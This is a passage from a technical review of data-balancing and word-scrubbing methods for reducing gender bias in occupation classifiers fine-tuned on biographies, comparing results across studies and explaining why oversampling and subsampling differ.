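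Eshuijs and colleagues added the gender label to the input of their reweighted classifier. The gap went from 7.1 to 7.2 points and accuracy from 80.1% to 80.2%, both within the normal variation between runs. They also tried removing much of the gender information from BERT's vectors before training. The gap was 7.4 points, so removing this information brought no further benefit once the data were balanced. These results strongly support the explanation based on likelihood ratios.

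Balancing still left gaps of 7 to 10 points in most of these tests. Some of the remaining gap could come from proxies whose link to gender differs between occupations. Small samples could also contribute, since a classifier has little to learn from when an occupation has only a few hundred men or women.

Equal numbers are also not always best. On the tweets, weighting the dialects equally within each label reduced the gap from 31.0 to 21.5 points. When Han and colleagues reversed the imbalance, so that the previously less common dialect made up 60% of each sentiment, the gap fell to 11.3 points. Accuracy rose from 71.6% to 74.5% because the test tweets were balanced, which made the link between dialect and sentiment misleading.

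Reweighting can also overcorrect. Eshuijs and colleagues tried the same weights with LinUCB, a simpler method that scores each occupation with a linear formula. It had recognised female nurses more reliably than male ones, but after reweighting it recognised male nurses more reliably. Its overall gap shrank only from 15.5 to 12.2 points.

### The need for gender labels

Unlike scrubbing, which requires only a list of words, balancing within labels requires the developer to know the gender recorded for every training example. The developer uses it to count the women and men under each label and to choose which examples to discard, repeat or weight. The finished classifier does not need this information. Kamiran and Calders designed their methods for this situation, in which a developer may use gender during training but not when making decisions about people.

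For the biographies, the gender labels come from the pronouns, so a developer who wants to combine the two remedies must record each person's gender before scrubbing the text. Other texts, such as résumés and product reviews, don't offer this source because people write them in the first person or without pronouns. Han and colleagues acknowledge that gender labels are normally unavailable. *fairlib* explains that privacy rules may prevent companies from collecting them, that collecting them may raise ethical concerns, and that only a few users disclose their gender publicly.

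A developer without gender labels can guess gender from first names, but even moderate errors undo much of the benefit of balancing. Suppose the guesses are wrong for 10% of women and 10% of men, and the developer uses them to balance the surgeons and nurses. Almost 40% of the people guessed to be female surgeons would be men, because there are so many more male surgeons to misclassify. Women would actually make up about 32% of the balanced surgeons and 76% of the balanced nurses. A word that occurs in every woman's text and no man's would still divide the odds of surgeon over nurse by 2.4, compared with 6 before balancing and 1 after balancing with correct labels.

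To balance more than one attribute, Han and colleagues suggest treating each combination of attributes as its own group. With $k$ two-valued attributes, there are $2^k$ groups per label, so balancing gender and one other such attribute across 28 occupations would involve 112 groups in total. Subsampling within a label can keep no more examples from each group than the smallest group contains, and an occupation with 136 women in total would have very few in some of its groups.

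## Four training sets compared on one task

Most studies of the biographies test either scrubbing or balancing, and the studies differ in their classifiers, word lists and test sets. In 2022, Orgad and colleagues compared both methods under the same conditions. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, an encoder with about 120 million parameters, on four versions of the training data: the original biographies, scrubbed biographies, a subsampled set and an oversampled set. Both resampled sets had equal numbers of women and men within each occupation.

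They trained each classifier for ten epochs (passes through the training data) and kept the version from the epoch with the highest validation accuracy. The encoder processed only the first 128 word pieces of each biography. They repeated the experiment with ten random seeds, each with its own split into training and test data. Each time, they subsampled the test biographies so that half the people in each occupation were women.

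The table gives averages over the ten runs. The average TPR gap is the sum divided by 28. A high sufficiency score means that a recruiter can't rely on a prediction such as "nurse" equally for women and men.

| Measure | Original | Scrubbed | Subsampled | Oversampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.1% | 85.1% | 86.1% | 85.2% |
| Sum of TPR gaps | 2.39 | 2.02 | 1.60 | 2.15 |
| Average TPR gap (points) | 8.5 | 7.2 | 5.7 | 7.7 |
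| Gap-imbalance correlation | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Sum of FPR gaps | 0.075 | 0.057 | 0.030 | 0.085 |
| Sufficiency | 9.45 | 4.93 | 1.22 | 8.32 |

Subsampling had the best score on all nine bias measures that Orgad and colleagues calculated from the classifier's output, and it did not reduce accuracy on this test set. Scrubbing and oversampling each lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Oversampling also increased the average FPR gap per occupation from 0.27 points to 0.30, a small but statistically significant change.

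Subsampling's advantage over scrubbing fits the earlier calculation with likelihood ratios, in which balancing weakened proxies as well as pronouns. By that calculation, oversampling should have worked better than it did, because repeating examples equalises the same ratios.

Results varied considerably between runs. If the spreads that Orgad and colleagues report are standard deviations and the results are normally distributed, a classifier trained on oversampled data would have a larger summed TPR gap than an untreated one about 23% of the time, compared with about 15% for scrubbing and 2% for subsampling. A developer who trains only one classifier of each kind could therefore easily reach the wrong conclusion about oversampling or scrubbing.

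### How much each method helps

The size of the benefit depends heavily on the measure. These are the reductions compared with the original training data:

| Measure | Scrubbing | Subsampling | Oversampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of TPR gaps | 16% | 33% | 10% |
| Gap-imbalance correlation | 8% | 58% | 4% |
| Sum of FPR gaps | 24% | 60% | 13% increase |
| Sufficiency | 48% | 87% | 12% |

Subsampling removed most of the correlation but only a third of the summed TPR gap. A rough calculation suggests why. Let $g$ be the average TPR gap and $r$ the gap-imbalance correlation. If $g$ is treated as a standard deviation, it splits into a part that follows the imbalance and a part that does not:

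$$g_{\text{imbalance}} = r\,g, \qquad g_{\text{other}} = \sqrt{1-r^2}\;g$$

The two parts are 6.5 and 5.5 points for the original data, and 1.8 and 5.4 points for the subsampled data. Subsampling apparently removed nearly three quarters of the first part, which follows the imbalance, and left the second almost unchanged. Scrubbing reduced the first part only to 5.1 points.

Some of the remaining 5.4 points is probably due to chance. Each test set would contain only about 34 female rappers and, after subsampling, 34 male ones. Even if a classifier's underlying rate were 75% for both genders, the measured gap would average about 8 points. Positive and negative errors do not cancel in the sum of absolute gaps, so no change to the training data could bring the sum to zero with a test set of this size.

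The correlation is therefore the better test of whether balancing worked as intended, but even the best of the four training sets left an average TPR gap of almost 6 points.

### Accuracy on a balanced test set

The equal accuracy of the original and subsampled classifiers may not hold for ordinary biographies, in which most surgeons are men and most nurses are women. Let $\pi_y$ again be the share of women in occupation $y$. The classifier's accuracy for that occupation is $\pi_y$ times the women's true positive rate plus $1-\pi_y$ times the men's. On a balanced test set it is the plain average of the two rates. The difference is

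$$\mathrm{Acc}_y^{\text{natural}} - \mathrm{Acc}_y^{\text{balanced}} = \left(\pi_y - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\mathrm{Gap}_y$$

If 15% of surgeons are women and a classifier's TPR for surgeons is 10 points lower for women than for men, its accuracy for surgeons is 3.5 points higher on the natural population than on a gender-balanced test set. A classifier with no TPR gap has the same accuracy on both. A balanced test set therefore removes the advantage that an untreated classifier gets from using gender.

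The counts published by Eshuijs and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the total. The share of women in an occupation differs from one half by 12.7 points on average, weighted by occupation size. If every gap were 8.5 points and favoured the majority gender, the untreated classifier would be about 1.1 points more accurate on the natural population than on a balanced one with the same mix of occupations. Subsampling would lose most of this advantage, so its true loss of accuracy may be around one point instead of zero. Han and colleagues found a larger loss of 2.9 points on unbalanced biographies, but their subsampled training set was much smaller.

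The mix of occupations also favours subsampling in this test. Orgad and colleagues subsampled the test set in the same way as the training set, so professors make up about 36% of both, but only about 26% of the oversampled training set. This mismatch could explain part of the accuracy that oversampling lost.

Orgad and Belinkov recommend balanced test sets to keep the measurement itself free of bias. This is reasonable for comparing how classifiers treat women and men. To find out how much a remedy reduces performance in use, a developer also needs a test set that resembles the biographies the classifier will process.

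### Gaps in the design

Orgad and colleagues did not combine scrubbing with balancing, although this would have required only two more training sets. The combination might work better than either method alone, but the benefit could be small, because neither method deals fully with proxies such as "midwife". Cheng, De-Arteaga and colleagues applied reweighting to scrubbed biographies in 2021, but they did not include a version that kept the pronouns, so their results do not show whether the combination works better.

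The four training sets also differed in size. With 64 biographies per update, ten epochs is roughly 40,000 updates on the original data, 30,000 on the subsampled data and 50,000 on the oversampled data. A fifth training set, a random sample of the original data that matched the subsampled set in size but kept the original gender imbalance, would have separated the effect of balance from the effect of less training. Reweighting, which keeps the number of examples the same, would also have been a useful comparison.

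Orgad and colleagues describe scrubbing as a change to the training data, but their gender probe's low accuracy in the scrubbed condition suggests that they also scrubbed the test biographies. If they did, the result applies only to a developer who scrubs every text the classifier will process.

The gap-imbalance correlation depends on the percentages used to calculate it, and the values here use those of the dataset before balancing. Orgad and colleagues also tried US labour statistics, which meant dropping six occupations that had no counterpart, but they published those results only as plots, without the new correlation for each training set. Subsampling's large advantage on this measure is therefore established only for the dataset's own percentages.

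Sufficiency depends even more on the test data. Orgad and Belinkov obtained a score of 1.94 for the untreated classifier on the original test set, 0.74 on an oversampled test set and 9.15 on a subsampled one. The subsampled score is twelve times the oversampled one, although both test sets have equal numbers of women and men in each occupation. The drop from 9.45 to 1.22 with subsampled training data is still a fair comparison because the test sets were alike, but the scores mean little outside this experiment.

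Precision is harder still to interpret. In the four-way comparison, the correlation between the precision gap and the percentage of women was 0.40 for the untreated classifier. Orgad and Belinkov reported −0.89 for the same type of classifier and test set, so the two papers probably calculate precision differently.

### Comparisons with larger models

No study published since 2022 appears to have repeated the four-way comparison with another encoder of this size or with a large language model. Orgad and colleagues repeated their own experiments with DeBERTa, another encoder, and reported similar trends, but did not publish its TPR gaps for each training set. Steed and colleagues, also in 2022, found a conflicting result for balancing.

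Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) did the closest recent work, in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*. They fine-tuned six language models to distinguish attorneys from paralegals. The models came from the Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families and had 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. In the unbalanced training set, 95% of the attorneys were men and 95% of the paralegals were women, so "she" multiplied the odds of paralegal over attorney by 19. In the balanced set, gender was unrelated to occupation. Each set had 1,000 biographies per occupation.

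The study compared training on balanced data with removing signs of gender from only the test biographies. To remove them, Claude Opus replaced gendered pronouns with "they", reduced first names to initials and rewrote other gendered words.

The table gives the average AUROC of the six models. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen paralegal a higher "paralegal" score than a randomly chosen attorney, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

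| Method | Same imbalance as in training | Balanced test set | Reversed imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced training | 0.992 | 0.793 | 0.378 |
| Unbalanced training, gender removed from test texts | 0.944 | 0.943 | 0.942 |
| Balanced training | 0.956 | 0.950 | 0.945 |

If the models were tested only on balanced data (the middle column), balanced training would appear to have only benefits. In the first column, it lowers AUROC by 0.036, because the untreated models could use gender as a reliable clue. In the last column, where most attorneys are women and most paralegals are men, the untreated models do worse than guessing.

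Fine-tuning caused most of this dependence on gender. The same models, prompted without fine-tuning, scored 0.814 on the first test set and 0.762 on the last. They were less accurate overall but much less sensitive to the change in test set.

Removing gender worked almost as well as balanced training here, while scrubbing was clearly worse than subsampling in Orgad and colleagues' experiment. One reason may be that Claude Opus removed more than a fixed word list can. The design also made removal easier. The dataset has too few male paralegals, so Matton and colleagues created many by changing the gendered words in women's biographies. The other wording stayed the same, so a proxy typical of women could occur in a biography now labelled male. The test therefore measures dependence on gender indicators much better than dependence on proxies.

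The near tie also depended on the training conditions. With a training imbalance of 75% instead of 95%, removal scored only 0.885 on the reversed test set, compared with 0.947 for balanced training. When the models also learned to predict the words of the biographies, removal scored slightly higher than balanced training at 75% imbalance and lower at 95%. Matton and colleagues used one training seed per model, so some of this variation may be due to chance. They did not report TPR gaps.

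Other recent studies test one of the remedies or a different kind of balancing:

- **Balancing occupations:** Kiashemshaki, Jalili Torkamani and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating a Bias Mitigation Scenario in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT on the biographies and compared oversampling with loss weights. For occupation prediction, both methods equalised the occupations, not the genders within them. Accuracy fell from 94.0% to 93.5% with oversampling and 93.7% with weights. The reported difference between the genders' prediction rates fell from 0.90 to 0.45 and 0.55. These cannot be ordinary differences for a single occupation, because even the most common one, professor, accounts for only about 30% of each gender.
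- **Subsampling a different task:** In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference* (2025), subsampling brought the rates of positive predictions for women and men closer together but lowered the F1 score from 0.626 to 0.593.
- **Neutral words in place of gendered ones:** *A Data-Centric Approach to Detecting and Mitigating Demographic Bias* (2025) made this change to clinical notes used to detect anxiety in children. Classifiers trained on the altered notes and tested on the original ones gained half a point of accuracy. Filtering text out at random produced the same gain, so the neutral words may not have caused it.
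- **Methods for finished models:** The tests of Llama-3.1 in *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* included five existing methods for reducing bias. They left the root mean square of the TPR gaps between 25.9 and 30.4 points, compared with 28.5 for the unmodified model. None of the five rows represents a model trained on scrubbed or balanced biographies.

### Altered text and general language models

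Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, altered training text on a larger scale and fine-tuned models of 0.6, 1 and 8 billion parameters on it. They removed strongly stereotyped sentences from a general text collection and created female versions of sentences about men. In the more careful version of this method, a language model checked grammar and context. This version changed about 80,000 sentences. Women's share of the gendered words rose from 28% to 42%.

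They did not train an occupation classifier or measure a TPR gap. They used general bias tests, such as checking whether a model prefers stereotyped sentences, and a completion task with openings like "The nurse is a". Their results therefore cannot confirm or contradict the four-way comparison, but they show why the untreated training set matters as a control.

On one test, where zero is ideal, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored −4.75 before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on altered text improved this to −1.41 or −1.55, depending on the version. Fine-tuning on unaltered text improved it more, to −1.16. Comparing the models trained on altered text only with the original model would have made the improvement look like an effect of the alterations, when it came from fine-tuning itself.

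The altered text did have an effect on the completion task. For stereotypically male occupations, the share of female words in Llama 3.1's completions was about 20% after fine-tuning on unaltered text and 47% after fine-tuning on the carefully altered text. The share also rose for stereotypically female occupations, from about 60% to 74%. Görge and colleagues attribute this overcorrection to their one-sided method, which added women without adding men in occupations such as nursing. Balancing within labels avoids this problem because it increases the relative weight of whichever gender is less common in each occupation.

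## Why discarding examples and repeating them give different models

Oversampling narrowed the TPR gaps of the fine-tuned RoBERTa far less than subsampling did, even though in theory subsampling, oversampling and reweighting within labels should all stop "she" from being evidence for an occupation. Oversampling and reweighting have the same training objective, because repeating a biography ten times adds as much to the loss as giving it a weight of ten.

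### The same training sets with a fixed encoder

Orgad and colleagues also froze RoBERTa and trained only the classification layer on the same four kinds of training set, with five random seeds each.

| Measure (fixed encoder) | Original | Scrubbed | Subsampled | Oversampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82.4% | 80.7% | 83.1% | 81.5% |
| Sum of TPR gaps | 3.09 | 3.15 | 1.62 | 1.55 |
| Gap-imbalance correlation | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
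| Sum of FPR gaps | 0.087 | 0.112 | 0.027 | 0.041 |

With the encoder frozen, oversampling halved the summed TPR gap, as subsampling did. It also lowered the gap-imbalance correlation from 0.84 to 0.44, though it had barely changed that correlation in the fine-tuned classifier. Training on oversampled data can therefore make a classifier rely less on gender, but most of this benefit disappears when the encoder is trained too.

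The two kinds of classifier differ greatly in how much they can memorise. The classification layer has about 21,500 weights and learns from roughly 256,000 different biographies, so it cannot fit each one individually, whereas the whole of RoBERTa has about 120 million parameters. The number of repetitions does not explain the difference, because the classification layer trained for 300 epochs and the whole model for ten.

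With a fixed encoder, scrubbing did not reduce the TPR gaps, and it increased the FPR gaps. This may be because a fixed encoder cannot adapt to sentences with missing words.

Orgad and colleagues tentatively suggest that oversampling helps less because training repeatedly on the same few people makes a model more likely to learn correlations. Research on memorisation offers a more detailed explanation.

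### How repeated examples lose their influence

With the usual training loss, the strength with which an example pushes up the model's score for the correct label is

$$w\,(1-p)$$

where $w$ is the example's weight or number of copies, and $p$ is the probability that the model already gives to the correct label. Among the nurses in the dataset, oversampling includes each man's biography about ten times for every woman's. If $p$ is 0.5 for everyone early in training, a man's biography has a push of 5 and a woman's a push of 0.5. The men's biographies then strongly discourage the model from treating "he" as evidence against "nurse".

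A large model can also fit these biographies by memorising details peculiar to each one, such as the name of a clinic. Once it gives the correct label a probability of 0.999, the ten copies together have a push of only 0.01, while a single woman's biography with a probability of 0.9 has a push of 0.1. The copies then have almost no effect on the rule that the model applies to new people, which can still use gender. The model has not memorised any details about a male nurse in the test set, so it may misclassify him.

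Byrd and Lipton (2018) observed this loss of influence in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* They trained networks to distinguish photographs of cats and dogs, giving one label up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, the weights had no clear effect on this number. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models gave an image the same label, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting values.

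Discarding images from one label did have a lasting effect on the predictions. Byrd and Lipton then weighted the loss to correct the imbalance they had created, but this did not work. In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021), Xu, Ye and Ruan later explained mathematically why weights matter less as training proceeds.

Byrd and Lipton found the same pattern when they fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases, but the effect faded only after far more training than usual. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, and the models with the most extreme weights needed over 100 to settle. Orgad and colleagues trained for ten, so the copies had probably lost only part of their influence. This would fit the small improvement they found, which makes memorisation a plausible explanation. However, they do not report how closely their model fitted the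 repeated biographies, and nobody has confirmed the explanation on this task.

### Why the general rule still uses gender

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, propose that large models tend to learn the solution that requires the least memorisation. This could explain why a large model would prefer a rule based on gender to one based on the work a person describes, which fading weights do not explain.

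Suppose that a training set contains 1,000 surgeons, of whom 150 are women, and 1,000 nurses, of whom 90 are men. A rule that guesses "surgeon" for every man and "nurse" for every woman fails for 240 people. Suppose also that the description of the work is unclear for a fifth of the people in every group, so that a rule based on the work fails for 400. The model must memorise whatever its rule gets wrong:

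| Training set | Different people | To memorise with the gender rule | To memorise with the work rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,000 | 240 | 400 |
| Oversampled | 2,000 | 240 | 400 |
| Subsampled | 480 | 240 | 96 |

Oversampling doesn't change this count, because a model that has memorised one copy of a biography has memorised them all. Subsampling leaves fewer biographies for a model using the work rule to memorise, because it discards hundreds of people for whom the gender rule was right. Real classifiers combine both kinds of evidence, so the example exaggerates the contrast.

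Sagawa and colleagues prove a version of this argument for a linear classifier. Each example has one feature that indicates the label, one that indicates the attribute linked to it (gender, in this case), and a large number of random features. A weight placed along one example's random features changes the prediction for that example and almost no other, which is how the classifier memorises. Training favours the smallest set of weights that fits every example. If $n$ is the number of examples and $n_{\min}$ the number for which the attribute points to the wrong label, the squared sizes of the weights satisfy

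$$\lVert w_{\text{attribute}}\rVert^2 \le a + b\,n_{\min}, \qquad \lVert w_{\text{label}}\rVert^2 \ge c\,n$$

for some positive constants $a$, $b$ and $c$. The first bound applies to the best solution that ignores the label feature, and the second to every solution that ignores the attribute feature. If exceptions are rare and the label feature is much noisier than the attribute feature, relying on the attribute takes smaller weights.

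Sagawa and colleagues tested the idea on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where the task was to decide whether a person has blond hair. Of the 162,770 training images, 22,880 show blond women and only 1,387 show blond men. The researchers trained networks of different sizes, weighting the four combinations of gender and hair colour equally, and recorded each network's error rate on the group it classified least accurately.

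The smallest network, which could not fit all its training images, had a worst-group error of 25.6%. The larger networks fitted every training image, including every blond man, but their worst-group error on new images rose above 60%. With subsampling, larger networks had lower error both for the worst group and on average. A large network trained on 3.4% of the images had a worst-group error of 15.1%, and its average error of 11.1% was about the same as the smallest network's.

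In experiments with artificial data, larger models stopped harming the smaller groups when the researchers made all the groups equal in size. Replacing the misleading feature with noise had the same effect. Both results support the explanation based on memorisation.

### How discarding examples moves the boundary

A geometric argument leads to the same conclusion without counting memorised examples. If a linear classifier can separate the training examples perfectly, long training without regularisation (a penalty or limit that discourages an overly close fit) moves it towards the maximum-margin boundary, which is as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Suppose one label has examples at −3 and −1 on a line, and the other has a single example at 2. The boundary is at 0.5, halfway between −1 and 2. Training on ten copies of the example at 2 leaves the boundary there, because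 the nearest points have not moved. Discarding the example at −1 shifts it to −0.5, halfway between −3 and 2.

Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) show in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* why such a shift tends to help the smaller group. A large sample usually contains more extreme values than a small one. For example, one label might have 10,000 examples from a normal distribution centred on −4, and the other 100 examples from a normal distribution centred on 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the larger group's most extreme example is at about −0.15 and the smaller group's is at about 1.49. The boundary lies midway between them, near 0.67, which is too close to the smaller group. With 100 examples of each label, it is near 0. New members of the smaller group are about 14 times as likely to be misclassified with the first boundary as with the second.

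When the labels are balanced but the groups within them, such as female and male surgeons, are not, the boundary tilts instead of shifting. If the larger groups spread out far enough, all the examples nearest the boundary come from them. Training then produces the same classifier as it would without the smaller groups, and that classifier uses gender.

The argument depends on the tails of the distribution. If values are spread evenly between fixed limits, large and small samples both reach almost to the limits, so discarding examples does not help. Chaudhuri and colleagues found that the features of real images have tails. They took a network already trained on CelebA and trained a new last layer on a subsample with equally sized groups. The worst group's accuracy rose from 36% to 83%, while average accuracy fell from 95% to 91%. They got nearly the same result after reducing each image to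 four numbers, which is closer to the simple setting of their theory.

In practice, training may stop long before the boundary reaches its theoretical position. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that on four datasets the last layer had still not converged to the maximum-margin solution after ten times the usual number of training steps. The geometry is therefore better evidence of the direction in which extra examples shift a classifier than of how far they shift it.

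### When repeating or weighting works as well

With the right training settings, oversampling and reweighting can match subsampling even in large models. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared the three methods on two image datasets and two text datasets. Waterbirds, one of the image datasets, shows birds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. CivilComments contains online comments, some toxic, that may mention groups such as Muslims or women. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" are a misleading clue.

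Both balancing methods made all combinations of label and attribute equally common. The reweighting method drew examples from the smaller groups more often, so in practice it was oversampling. The researchers also tested group DRO, a more complex method that keeps raising the weight of the groups with the highest loss. For each method, they tried 50 combinations of settings and chose the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data.

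| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Subsampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 79.7 | 84.3 | 85.6 | 86.9 |
| Waterbirds | 85.5 | 87.6 | 89.1 | 87.1 |
| CivilComments | 61.3 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 69.9 |
| MultiNLI | 67.6 | 69.6 | 68.9 | 78.0 |
| Average | 73.5 | 78.4 | 78.8 | 80.5 |

Reweighting and subsampling performed almost equally well, and group DRO was clearly better only on MultiNLI. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the misleading clue in MultiNLI, negation, is too weak to justify a remedy as strong as reweighting or subsampling, since few of the sentences contain it.

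Reweighting depended much more on regularisation than subsampling did. When the researchers considered only models without early stopping and with a weak penalty on large parameters (L2 regularisation, or weight decay), average worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for reweighting and 1.5 points for subsampling. L2 regularisation discourages a model from driving its training loss towards zero, so the example weights keep some influence. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation restored part of the effect of weighting, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, did not.

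Early stopping helps because the model has less time to memorise the repeated examples. It also makes repeating examples more like discarding them. Idrissi and colleagues estimate that their best reweighted CelebA model had seen only 44% of the images in the larger groups when training stopped, so it had in effect trained on a subsample.

The results also depend on how the final model is chosen. Choosing by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 17.2 points for reweighting and 10.4 points for subsampling. Ordinary training also benefits from a good choice, which helps explain why its worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 79.7% in this study but 36% in that of Chaudhuri and colleagues, although both used the same type of network. Orgad and colleagues chose by average accuracy, which may have put oversampling at a disadvantage.

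Oversampling and subsampling also nearly tied in more recent results for text. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on clinical notes and online posts in which one label was four times as common in one data source as in another, and reversed this relationship in the test data. Averaged over three datasets, worst-group accuracy was 57% with ordinary training, 64% with oversampling and 65% with subsampling. None of the 15 more complex methods exceeded 62%. Oversampling also helped on datasets in which the attribute was sex, race or genre. The researchers chose their settings by worst-group accuracy. The imbalance was also milder than among nurses in the biographies, so each repeated example needed fewer copies.

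A fixed encoder also usually makes weighting work better than subsampling, but not always. With BERT frozen, reweighting within labels beat subsampling in Eshuijs and colleagues' experiments but not in Han and colleagues' experiments.

### Retraining only the last layer

A developer can train the encoder on all the data and balance only the examples used for the classification layer. In this method, called last-layer retraining, the developer first trains the whole model in the ordinary way, then freezes the encoder and trains a new classification layer on examples held out from the first round of training. In the best-known version, deep feature reweighting, the held-out examples include equal numbers from every group. The method assumes that the encoder has already learned features that work for the smaller groups, and that the old classification layer relied too heavily on misleading features.

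Earlier researchers had reported that retraining helped even when the held-out examples were as unbalanced as the original data. Hill and colleagues first suspected that ordinary training maps all the training examples of a label to nearly the same vector, and that new examples avoid this problem. They found no strong evidence of this in training runs of normal length.

They then varied the size of the smaller groups from 5% to 100% of the larger ones, separately for each stage. Retraining brought significant gains only when the held-out examples were better balanced than the original training set. On MultiNLI, ordinary training of the whole model did better than any version of retraining.

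Hill and colleagues also found results similar to those with RoBERTa. When they trained a whole network on CelebA with extra weight on the rarer label, blond hair, its worst-group accuracy was very poor. Retraining only the last layer, again with balanced labels, raised this accuracy to the level of the best fully trained network. They attribute the poor result to how the whole network trains, because retraining the last layer with the same balancing methods did not cause the same instability.

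Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, use last-layer retraining to give each example its own weight. Their method needs group labels for only a small target set, which would suit a developer who knows the gender of few of the people in the data. After training the encoder, it repeats three steps:

1. Train the last layer on held-out examples with their current weights.
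2. Estimate how a small increase in each example's weight would change the loss of each group in the target set.
3. Raise the weights of examples that would reduce the loss, with more attention to the groups that have the highest error rates.

The estimate in the second step is called an influence function:

$$I_i = -\,\nabla L_{\text{group}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i$$

Here $\nabla \ell_i$ is the gradient of the loss for example $i$, $\nabla L_{\text{group}}$ is the gradient of the group's loss, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted training loss. A negative value means that more weight on the example would lower the group's loss. Calculating $H^{-1}$ for a whole network would take far too much computation, but it is feasible for the last layer. That layer's limited capacity also prevents the example weights from losing their effect. On average, the method improved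 worst-group accuracy by 1.0 point over the best earlier method with the same number of group labels.

### The cost of a small group

Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying subsampling first, because it is fast and depends less on the training settings. In their tests, an epoch took 5 minutes with subsampling and 33 minutes with reweighting.

Subsampling within labels keeps most of the biographies, but the loss is serious where one gender has only a few hundred examples. A training set of the usual size includes only about 188 male dietitians, so subsampling reduces the dietitian biographies from almost 2,600 to 376. A specialist term that occurs in 1% of them would appear in about 26 biographies before subsampling and about four afterwards, which leaves the classifier little chance to learn its meaning. The result also depends more on which 188 women happen to remain.

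Classifiers need more data for some tasks than for others. The smallest of the four groups in Waterbirds has 56 images, so subsampling kept only 224 of 4,795, but it still produced the best result on that dataset. A network pre-trained on millions of other images apparently needs very few examples to learn to tell waterbirds from landbirds. On MultiNLI, subsampling kept about 9,100 of 206,000 sentence pairs and improved worst-group accuracy by only 1.3 points.

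Subsampling can even harm the smallest group if the developer balances only the labels, because random discarding may remove some of the few examples that contradict the misleading clue. In tests by Idrissi and colleagues, subsampling by label alone reduced worst-group accuracy on CivilComments from 61.3% to 51.2%. Tan, Sheng and colleagues point out that subsampling is also hard to apply to attributes with many values, such as a patient's other illnesses, because the rarest value limits the size of the whole balanced dataset.

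Drawing several subsamples recovers some of the discarded information. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) freezes the encoder and replaces the classification layer with a group of simple classifiers, each trained on a different balanced subset of held-out data. Each classifier has one vector per label and favours the label whose vector is nearest to the input's. A penalty discourages the classifiers from choosing similar vectors for the same label, and the final prediction averages their probabilities. The method balances only the labels if group labels are unavailable, but the researchers recommend balancing the attributes too when they are known. On nine datasets, it often achieved higher worst-group accuracy than the best earlier methods. For the dietitians, the classifiers could together learn from many more of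 the women, but still from only the same 188 men.

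## Studies in which balancing left the gap in place

In the four-way comparison by Orgad and colleagues, subsampling within each occupation reduced the summed TPR gap by a third and the correlation between an occupation's gap and its gender imbalance by more than half. Two other groups subsampled the biographies in the same way and found almost no effect. A notable difference is that these two groups used texts without pronouns.

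### Balancing scrubbed biographies

In 2022, Steed and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on the scrubbed version of the biographies. They measured bias in each occupation as the log ratio of the women's true positive rate to the men's. The classifier labelled 86.3% of biographies correctly. Male surgeons were about 1.3 times as likely as female surgeons to be labelled correctly, a log ratio of about −0.26.

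The researchers then discarded biographies of the more common gender in each occupation until the numbers were equal, and fine-tuned the model again. The 28 new log ratios had a correlation of 0.94 with the old ones. Steed and colleagues concluded that resampling has little effect on a pre-trained model. They pointed out that it changes how many biographies use each pronoun, but not the sentences in which the other words appear.

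Baksi and colleagues repeated the experiment with BERT in 2024, again on scrubbed biographies and for three epochs. They describe the bias as "mostly invariant" and the correlation between the two sets of results as perfect, but give no figure. Their design closely follows the earlier one, so it extends the result to a second encoder but has the same limitations. They nevertheless state in their abstract that even slight changes to how often words occur together have a significant effect on bias. Deleting 75 gender-related words did reduce the bias, which fits that claim, but their resampling result does not.

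Steed and colleagues also suggest that pre-training may make balancing less effective. Their toxicity experiment supports this for deleted comments, but the evidence from the biographies is weaker. A RoBERTa model trained from random parameters reached 80.4% accuracy, and its log ratios correlated at 0.93 with those of the pre-trained version, so the pattern of bias came mostly from the biographies themselves. A direct test would compare balanced and unbalanced biographies for a model without pre-training, but the paper reports no such comparison.

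### What a correlation of 0.94 allows

Like the gap-imbalance correlation, this figure does not depend on the size of the gaps. It would have been exactly 1 even if balancing had cut every log ratio to a third of its size. The rank correlation of 0.85 that Steed and colleagues report has the same weakness. It means about 350 of the 378 pairs of occupations stayed in the same order.

The figure does limit how far balancing can have weakened the link between the gaps and the share of women. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the gaps before and after balancing, and let $r$ and $r'$ be the gap-imbalance correlations before and after. Any three sets of numbers satisfy

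$$r' \ge r\rho - \sqrt{(1-r^2)(1-\rho^2)}$$

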